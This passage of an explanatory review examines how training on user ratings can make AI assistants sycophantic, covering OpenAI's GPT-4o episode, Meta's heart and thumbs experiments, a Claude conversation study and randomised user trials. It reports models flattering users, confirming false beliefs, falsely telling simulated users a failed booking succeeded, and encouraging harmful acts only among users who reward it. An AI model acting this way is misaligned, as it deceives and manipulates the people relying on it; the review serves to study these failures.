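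Several changes that each look harmless could together make training favour flattery. As an invented example, suppose the combined rewards put a frank answer 0.40 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the gap 0.15 towards flattery. Any one change alone leaves the frank answer 0.25 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.05 ahead, so training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed the problem.

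OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. A role for memory is plausible, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found more inappropriate agreement when models received a short profile of the user.

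OpenAI's statements also leave unclear how new the use of thumbs was. The company first described them as a regular part of teaching its models, but later described an additional reward introduced in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs differently or given them less weight.

### The version that brought users back

OpenAI also considered return visits alongside thumbs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, a test version known internally as "HH" became the favourite because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it. The newspaper also found that the share of users returning each day and each week had become a key measure of success under Nick Turley,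 the head of ChatGPT.

Both the newspaper and OpenAI said that user data outweighed the testers' doubts. But the newspaper described a specific warning about sycophancy, whereas OpenAI described a vague sense that something was off. The newspaper also singled out return visits, while OpenAI wrote more generally about users liking the model. The two accounts of the data are compatible, because thumbs ratings could have shaped the model during training and return visits could have decided whether OpenAI released it.

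As a remedy, OpenAI's first statement promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But return visits, which cover a longer period than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, reportedly favoured the sycophantic version. People return to an assistant that is useful, but also to one that tells them what they want to hear. The newspaper identified nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, but a company that counts return visits would record growing dependence on a chatbot as a success.

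### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before launch.
- It would improve its tests and add ones for sycophancy.
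- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The tests for sycophancy appeared three months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). By then the company also used them in training, where it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. Shapira and colleagues later proposed a similar approach, subtracting a penalty for agreement. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

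The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, so the rollback had not removed the problem. The Decoder also notes that the version OpenAI restored in April had sycophancy issues. The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a measure of sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, welcomes the end of obvious flattery but warns that such training may eventually leave a subtler kind that users don't notice. The fall in real traffic doesn't rule this out, since a grader that misses subtle flattery in tests would miss it there too.

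The system card gives no level of sycophancy that would have stopped the launch, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have acted on its promise to block releases. OpenAI also kept learning from users through GPT-5's router, which chose the model to answer each question. The company trained the router continuously on signals such as users' preferences between answers, when they switched models, and measured correctness. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

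When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's friendliness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities by October. The complaints are weak evidence that users had enjoyed the sycophancy, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its readiness to agree. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and would have objected to any replacement. Others may have wanted its warmth and been happy for an equally warm assistant to correct them.

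### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta tested the effect of a user signal more directly by training three versions of a model that differed only in how heavily heart reactions were weighted. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart by holding down on a reply. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. People who already like the chatbot are likely both to leave hearts and to keep using it, so the association isn't evidence that earning more hearts makes people stay.

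Researchers at Meta trained a small model to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, so they raised the share to one in ten in the million training examples. They then trained three versions of a larger model, using rewards for helpfulness as judged by paid raters, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

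| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative, and hearts are very rare to begin with. Out of a million replies, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate version. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

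The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while the length of replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the original data, people had often used a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained models learned this association. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and in one example a Love-optimised model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

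The fall in helpfulness is a warning, but it comes from a model's estimate of paid raters' judgments. Users and raters may value different things, which is why Han and colleagues set out to train on hearts. The goodbyes are better evidence of a problem, since it is hard to see how an early farewell helps someone who has just said hello. Safety scores also fell by a similar amount in both versions.

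The model of hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being turned down. This was the closest the experiment came to finding a bad-news penalty. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. They didn't examine corrections, which might also get low scores. The safety reward usually wouldn't offset those, since it wouldn't favour, for example, telling a user that their short story needs a new ending.

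Meta found that a developer could also use the heart predictor outside training, to predict how users will react to a model before releasing it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone. In April 2025, OpenAI made the mistake of letting a measure of this general kind decide a launch despite other evidence against it.

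### Why another Meta team kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Another team at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team openly aimed to increase engagement, so it had good reason to use signals of what users enjoyed. It trained models to predict whether a user would leave a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart or a written comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

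Two of these predictors, for thumbs-up and continued chatting, broadly agreed with the preference model the team had trained on paid annotators' choices. But the team found four biases that made such predictors unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night. A predictor trained on these thumbs learns to credit the pleasantries, even if the user was grateful for something ten messages earlier. The assistant can produce pleasantries at any point, so training it on this predictor encourages flattery and farewells, much as training on hearts did. People naturally say thank you at the end, and the error comes from attaching their thanks to the last message.

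Users often left no thumb on a clarifying question but did leave one on the full answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Someone asking about flu treatment may get better advice from an assistant that first asks how long they have been ill, but that question would score badly. This could also discourage an assistant from admitting that it doesn't know enough to answer.

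The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts these reactions can therefore do well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. Such a score is at best useless for choosing between two replies in the same conversation, and at worst could reward a character for steering the conversation towards activities that people tend to rate highly.

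The predictor relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages and too little on the latest reply. A dull reply to a user who was already happy could score well. By the same logic, good answers might score lower if they came after a correction that annoyed the user.

Nie and colleagues link the thumbs users give when saying goodbye to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The similarity is limited, because wishing a user good night too often is irritating but doesn't endorse a false belief or a bad decision. None of the four biases requires users to dislike corrections, so training on thumbs can produce a pleasing, evasive assistant even if every user would welcome the truth.

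The team kept the two best predictors but used them only in a limited role. For each prompt it generated several replies, used the predictors' scores to help choose the best, and trained the model to imitate that reply. It still relied mainly on the annotators' preference model. An earlier failure had made the team wary of optimising any score too hard. For the twelfth version of the model, a preference model trained on user conversations rated the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, but a similar one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried this version, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Thumbs didn't cause that failure, but they are a noisier signal than the annotators' choices, and optimising for them could more easily lead to the same problem.

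In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the preference model scored them, so that it couldn't reward their use. After 120 steps of training, the average number of emojis per reply had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team tested only emojis, but if agreement spreads in the same way, it could grow even if a developer removed every trace of it from the ratings.

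### The people who press nothing

Users give a heart to only one in 1,000 replies from Meta's chatbot. The heart predictor treats the other 999 alike, whether the user loved, hated or ignored them. A refusal or correction can therefore get a low score without annoying anyone, if it is the kind of reply that people read and accept but rarely heart.

Thumbs offer a negative option, but few people use either button, and those who do may have stronger feelings than the rest. Suppose 1,000 people receive a correction about antibiotics and flu, and another 1,000 receive an answer that agrees with them. The figures below are invented:

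| | Correction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased with the answer | 700 | 600 |
| Share of pleased users who press thumbs-up | 1% | 5% |
| Displeased with the answer | 300 | 400 |
| Share of displeased users who press thumbs-down | 5% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 7 and 15 | 30 and 4 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs | 32% | 88% |

More people were pleased with the correction, but its ratings are far worse because those who resented it were more likely to press a button. An A/B test wouldn't solve this, because even when random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, the answer they see still affects who chooses to rate it. The bias could also run the other way if people who dislike an answer leave without rating it.

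A thumbs-down is still a useful reason to investigate because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong. Problems arise when a developer treats the balance of thumbs as a measure of quality and trains on it without checking what people objected to.

The people who leave feedback, and what they leave it about, can also change over time even if the buttons stay the same. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to complain, and emotional or personal conversations may make up more of the feedback.

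### Thumbs on conversations with Claude

The last point comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. (Mrinank Sharma also led Anthropic's 2023 analysis of raters.) The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of leading users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

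The first of these risks overlaps most with sycophancy. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, false beliefs most often came from Claude confirming what users already thought, and rarely from Claude making something up. Some users described everyday events as proof that people were stalking them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Serious cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users seldom tested whether a belief was true and mostly built on Claude's reassurance.

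Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the difference isn't only due to people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Approval was above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation, but well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral judgement in a way that conflicted with their values. The researchers explain the low ratings by how they identified this second group, whose members often expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted and deciding it didn't sound like them. Users who have come to believe a falsehood have no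 such reason to rate the conversation badly, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a poor guide to whether an answer was true.

The study has an important gap as evidence of a bad-news penalty, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a version of Claude that challenged them. People who confide in a chatbot may be grateful for any sympathetic reply, including one that gently disagrees. Each thumb also applied to a whole conversation, so the user may have liked something other than the risky part. Randomised experiments deal with this problem by having some users talk to an assistant that agrees and others to one that objects.

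Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured risky answers, as users had favoured risky conversations. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, generated up to 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as risky as answers picked at random. This suggests that the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged risky ones. However, the AI grader that decided which answers were risky was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest preference in either direction.

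### Simulated users who punish bad news

If users penalise bad news, an assistant in training can do more than agree with them more often. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training method used labels that marked single answers as good or bad, as real thumbs ratings do.

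One test separated the penalty for bad news from ordinary sycophancy unusually well, because the user held no mistaken belief for the assistant to endorse. A simulated user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. When the assistant reported the error, the user tended to give a thumbs-down. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, to talk them out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York, or to keep asking for details as though there had been no error.

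In another test, simulated users told a chatbot playing a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company watching its average ratings would have little chance of noticing, because overall approval would rise by only two percentage points even if every one of those users switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up.

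This kind of targeting depends on the model having information about the person who will judge its response. It usually has none about a paid rater who judges responses to other people's prompts, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. Live users reveal information about themselves in what they write, and so do raters who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did. Training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts may therefore allow an assistant to learn which people to flatter, as well as how often to do it.

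The usual precautions worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it was up to three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that an AI judge flagged as harmful was more effective in some settings. In the booking test, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model began steering users away from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. Scores on the sycophancy tests from Anthropic's 2023 study often did not change after training.

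Williams and colleagues wrote the penalty into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how common it is among real ones. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough, and the result for the 2% supports this, provided the model can tell who those users are. Their models were small by present standards (27 billion parameters at most), and the situations were simple. A real traveller would eventually find out that there was no booking, though often long after giving feedback.

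A developer can reward unwelcome truths directly if it knows what the truth is. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model broken tools and impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. Because OpenAI had broken the tools itself, it knew which answers were honest and could reward them without any user's approval. In a test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When researchers asked about images they had removed, the rate fell from 87% to 9%. The two models differed in other ways, so the new rewards may not explain the whole improvement.

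## Randomised experiments on how users rate assistants that agree or object

In most randomised experiments, people rated an agreeing assistant higher than an objecting one, but in a few, people trusted the agreeing assistant less under some conditions. Much of this apparent conflict arises because researchers compared agreement with quite different alternatives, including outright disapproval, neutrality, and the ordinary behaviour of a commercial assistant.

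### Approval or blame in a real quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one over excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business. They discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Afterwards they rated the assistant and answered questions about the conflict.

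| Measure | Affirming assistant compared with the disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +8% |
| Trust in its moral character | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |

The 9% difference in quality is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a random user of the affirming assistant would give a higher rating than a random user of the other assistant about 59% of the time. This modest preference happens to match how often raters chose the more validating answer in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, though the two figures come from very different measurements.

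In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants again rated affirming replies higher for quality, by up to 15%. One of these experiments also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, and they rated its quality about 0.6 points lower when they thought it was an AI.

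The affirming replies also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received an affirming reply, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received a disapproving one. If the forum's readers were right, participants gave lower ratings to the reply with better advice.

The live conversations are harder to interpret. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some had probably done little wrong but were blamed anyway, which is a good reason to give a low rating. The live result therefore mixes a penalty for bad news with a fair response to bad advice.

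The affirming assistant was also the more typical of the two. It endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did, while the other condemned them as a matter of policy. The experiment shows that people prefer something like an ordinary 2025 assistant to a severe one, but it doesn't show how they would rate an assistant that objects only when it has good reason.

### Splitting the gap in two

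A preference for approval over disapproval could come from liking the approval, disliking the disapproval, or both. With a neutral assistant in between, the gap splits into two parts:

affirming − objecting = (affirming − neutral) + (neutral − objecting)

The reward for affirming is how far the affirming assistant scores above a neutral one, and the penalty for objecting is how far the disapproving assistant scores below it. In the live conversations, the affirming assistant scored about 5.6 for quality and the disapproving one about 5.1. The whole gap would have been a penalty if a neutral assistant had scored 5.6, or a reward if it had scored 5.1.

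When a preference model chooses between an agreeing answer and a correction, only the combined effect of the penalty for objecting and the reward for affirmation matters, but their separate sizes affect the assistant's other behaviour. A penalty for objecting teaches it to keep quiet about a mistake, for example by drafting the request for antibiotics without comment, while a reward for affirmation teaches it to praise the user's judgement even when the user has made no mistake.

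Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and gets practical suggestions, but no comment on their own part in it, may reasonably conclude that they did nothing wrong.

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built three versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and conversational style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the challenging version questioned them and offered counterarguments, and the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even without being told to, a second step removed validating phrases from the neutral version's drafts.

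In the last of the five studies, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They exchanged three messages with each of three assistants, in random order and without knowing how the assistants differed, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. This resembles a preference comparison in which the person who wrote the prompt also does the rating, except that each person judged three short conversations instead of two answers. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance, and between 20% and 25% chose each of the other two.

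The neutral and challenging assistants were within about five percentage points of each other. If people mainly disliked objections, the neutral assistant should have scored close to the sycophantic one and well above the challenging one. On these figures, most of the preference for the sycophantic assistant looks like a reward for affirmation.

The first choices alone don't settle this, however, because they don't show which assistant the sycophantic version's supporters would have ranked second. Many of them may have preferred neutrality to a challenge. The two other assistants may also have split the votes of people who dislike flattery. Against just one alternative, the sycophantic assistant might have led by about 55 to 45, a much smaller lead than it had over either rival separately.

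The reasons participants gave also suggest that affirmation influenced their choices. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

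A separate study of 391 people had similar results. Users of the sycophantic assistant rated it higher for emotional support (by about half a standard deviation) and for recognising their strengths (by almost three-quarters of a standard deviation) than users of the neutral assistant rated theirs. The two groups' ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. An assistant could therefore win an overall comparison by making people feel understood, without giving better advice.

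Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 1,099 people about a conflict after one conversation with an assistant. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. This suggests that approving and disapproving replies led to different judgements in the *Science* experiments partly because of the disapproving replies, which may have made people reconsider. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams asked different questions.

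### An accuracy-first assistant against the default

Developers usually start from an assistant that already agrees a good deal and ask whether to make it firmer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used that starting point, comparing GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to three altered versions. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, disagree when appropriate, keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

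The researchers first tested the four versions without human users. In one test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. In others, GPT-4o judged how each version responded to requests for advice and to statements that contained assumptions. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The last three rows of the table give the difference from the accuracy-first version after statistical adjustment.

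| | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Respect | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Trust | – | +0.52 | Not significant | Not significant |

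Before adjustment, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge when nobody pushed back, so the accuracy-first instructions had made the model firmer but not more knowledgeable.

Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any rating, although the strongly sycophantic one abandoned the truth under pressure far more often. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 points. But the estimates show no sign of one, and the default scored slightly higher on satisfaction. The default may already have agreed about as much as people wanted, since it validated the user in more than three-quarters of its replies.

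The accuracy figures come from factual questions and a simulated user, while the people in the experiment discussed whether to ban single-use plastics, adopt a four-day week or moderate social media more strictly, so none of them gave a low rating to a correct answer. An objection on these questions can only be a counterargument, not a correction of a plain error. The results show that instructions which make a model more reliable on facts also make it less popular in debate. Naveed and Fain point out that they can't tell whether users would prefer the less accurate answer if they could see both qualities in the same conversation.

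People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. This probably doesn't feel like a benefit when they rate the assistant, though some people might count it as one.

In a second experiment, 198 other people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on two complaint emails they had written. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, and those with the default added about nine. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably, so at least on a task this simple, users judging purely by results would have had little reason to reward the accuracy-first version's firmer feedback.

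### Too much validation

If ratings stop rising once an assistant is as agreeable as the default, they might fall when it is more agreeable than that. Yu and Rau (2026) looked for this drop in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. They showed people written accounts of conflicts, each with a reply from an AI assistant, and varied the reply over five levels. A critical reply questioned the user's view, a neutral one took no side, and an affirmative one gave polite, limited support. A sycophantic reply took the user's side and praised them, and a hyper-sycophantic one glorified them. In all, 501 people rated replies about personal conflicts and 502 rated replies about work conflicts.

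Trust and perceived competence both rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. Critical replies seemed the least warm and affirmative ones generally the warmest. For personal relationships, though, the most extravagant replies regained some warmth, perhaps because people in a painful quarrel want support more than analysis.

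Unlike the choice among three assistants, this experiment suggests that people penalise objections as well as reward affirmation, since they trusted critical replies less than neutral ones. That fits people's dislike of human messengers who bring bad news. But Yu and Rau defined the critical level as corrective and challenging in tone, and the highest level as effusive and deferential, so the results can't separate a dislike of criticism from a dislike of its tone.

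The questionnaire may also have made flattery look worse than it would in ordinary use. Besides trust, participants rated whether the assistant was siding with the user just to please them and whether its praise seemed exaggerated, and such questions encourage suspicion. The published statistics also imply that each person rated about ten replies, so the gushing ones probably stood out against more measured ones. A ChatGPT user who sees only one answer isn't asked these questions and has no other replies to compare it with.

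The upside-down U helps reconcile the results. The neutral assistant that lost to the sycophantic one had its validating phrases removed, and the accuracy-first assistant that lost to the default validated people much less than the default did, so both comparisons were on the rising side of the curve. Moving from the default to stronger flattery crossed the top, where ratings hardly change or begin to fall. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judges saw no advantage in gushing rewrites of ordinary answers, probably because that comparison was also near the top.

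People discussing their own situation mostly chose the assistant that took their side, while people reading about somebody else's conflict, who had no need to feel understood, were content with a neutral reply. A paid rater judging other people's prompts might therefore reward balance where the person who wrote the prompt would reward support.

### When an echo is no use

The clearest evidence against a general preference for agreement comes from factual questions. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, participants wrote down their own answer, checked it with an assistant and then submitted a final answer. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could skip it after that. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version designed to always agree with them.

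With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people (94%) used the assistant and followed its answers on all three questions. With the agreeing version, 29 of 50 (58%) did. Self-reported trust rose among users of the standard version and fell among users of the agreeing version.

These participants had asked the assistant to check a guess, and an assistant that repeats the guess hasn't checked it. The same would be true for someone who doesn't know whether antibiotics work on flu and wants to find out. Someone describing a quarrel or defending a political opinion may want something other than a check. The standard ChatGPT also gave independent answers, so the experiment compared an assistant that provided information with one that repeated the user's guess. This gives little evidence of how people would rate an assistant that agreed with them only occasionally.

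Only half the participants in each group learned the correct answers as they went along, so Carro concludes that people distrusted the agreement itself and not just the errors it caused. The statistics support this less well than the participants' comments do. Among users of the agreeing version, self-reported trust fell significantly for those who learned the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26). With about 25 people in each subgroup, the study could have missed a real drop, but people may also need to see an assistant fail before they trust it less.

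Carro rejected 70 of the experiment's participants (41%), some because the agreeing version hadn't followed its instructions and had answered accurately. That could happen in only one of the two groups, so the exclusions may have made the groups less alike and made the agreeing version seem more blatant than it was. Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated, and that the experiment can't show whether participants reacted to its substance or its tone.

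### How much depends on manner

A system prompt that makes an assistant disagree with users also tends to change its tone. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the accuracy-first version's ratings fell further behind on respect than on satisfaction or trust, even though its instructions told it to be respectful. People may have been rating its tone as much as the opinions it expressed.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept to a balanced view. Its manner was either complimentary, with praise for the user's thoughtfulness, or neutral and factual. This made four combinations:

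| | Moved towards the user's view | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral manner** | Seemed more authentic, gained trust | Comparison |
| **Complimentary manner** | Seemed less authentic, lost trust | Comparison |

People trusted a plain-mannered assistant more if it changed its position to match their opinion. Neither assistant in that comparison offered praise, so tone can't easily explain the difference. When the assistant also complimented people, changing its position to match theirs reduced their trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as sincere but suspect a strategy when they see two together.

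In this experiment, agreement increased trust most when the assistant's manner was neutral. This is more worrying than the finding the experiment is often cited for, that sycophancy reduces trust, because a developer who removed the compliments but kept the agreement could end up with an assistant that users trust more but have less reason to trust. The experiment covered only one topic, with about 56 people per combination, and compared agreement with balanced responses, so it can't show how people would react to a polite objection.

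Cheng and colleagues varied approval and friendliness separately in one of their vignette experiments in *Science*. They took GPT-4o's affirming replies and had the model rewrite them in the same style to find the user at fault. They then made a second version of every reply that sounded like a close friend. Friendliness didn't significantly change the effect of approval on ratings of quality or on people's intention to return, so friendly replies still scored lower on both when they objected than when they approved.

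Friendliness did matter for moral trust, meaning whether the assistant seemed honest, considerate and well-meaning. The estimates imply that approval raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the replies were plain and by almost nothing when they were friendly. This interaction was only just significant, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds, a friendly manner can persuade people that a critic means well, but they still rate criticism lower than approval. Similarly, people dislike a human messenger less when they know the messenger has good intentions.

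*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political topics such as gun control and abortion. Participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had been instructed to take a side. A developer who asked raters to choose the less biased answer could therefore increase the penalty for disagreeing with users.

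*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, which divided both kinds of chatbot into those that gave facts and those that only validated or disagreed. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation, while one-sided facts accounted for the change in their opinions. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that attitudes in the first experiment became 2.68 percentage points more extreme with a validating chatbot and 2.28 points less extreme with a challenging one.

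If enjoyment depends on validation and not on which facts a chatbot gives, an assistant might be able to deliver unwelcome facts without losing much approval, provided that it treats the user's concerns as reasonable. This is a guess, because none of the chatbots in the experiment combined validation with opposing facts. The approach is promising for correcting factual errors, because an assistant can sympathise with someone who feels ill and still tell them that antibiotics won't help. It is less promising when the assistant has to blame the user morally, because the unwelcome message is that the user's conduct was not reasonable.

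### A reward for affirmation, up to a point

These experiments give stronger evidence that users reward affirmation than that they separately penalise objections. People prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that disapproves or stays neutral. Where all three were compared, the neutral assistant did little better than the one that challenged the user. The evidence that users rate objections below neutral replies comes mainly from written scenarios in which the critical replies also sounded harsher. Tone changes the size of these effects and can reverse the effect on trust, but it doesn't explain all of them. Agreement increased trust even without compliments, and users still gave disapproving replies lower quality ratings when the assistant was friendly.

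Ratings also seem to stop rising once an assistant agrees about as much as ordinary assistants already do. Training on such ratings would therefore tend to keep an assistant at an agreeable default more than it would push it towards more and more praise. That default is still a problem for users with false beliefs, since the default version of GPT-5.4-mini ended up with the wrong answer on four in ten questions when a simulated user kept insisting on it.

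Both conclusions concern what people think straight after a conversation. Most of the experiments gave participants a single session and a questionnaire, whereas many users of real assistants come back repeatedly and never fill in a questionnaire. Ibrahim and colleagues did the most to address the single-session limitation. Their study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no assistant. The rest discussed personal problems with one of the three assistants in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

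Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral or challenging one, and their sense of being understood grew. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A developer who waited three weeks before collecting ratings would still have found the sycophantic version rated higher, but the ratings would not have shown this effect on users' social satisfaction.

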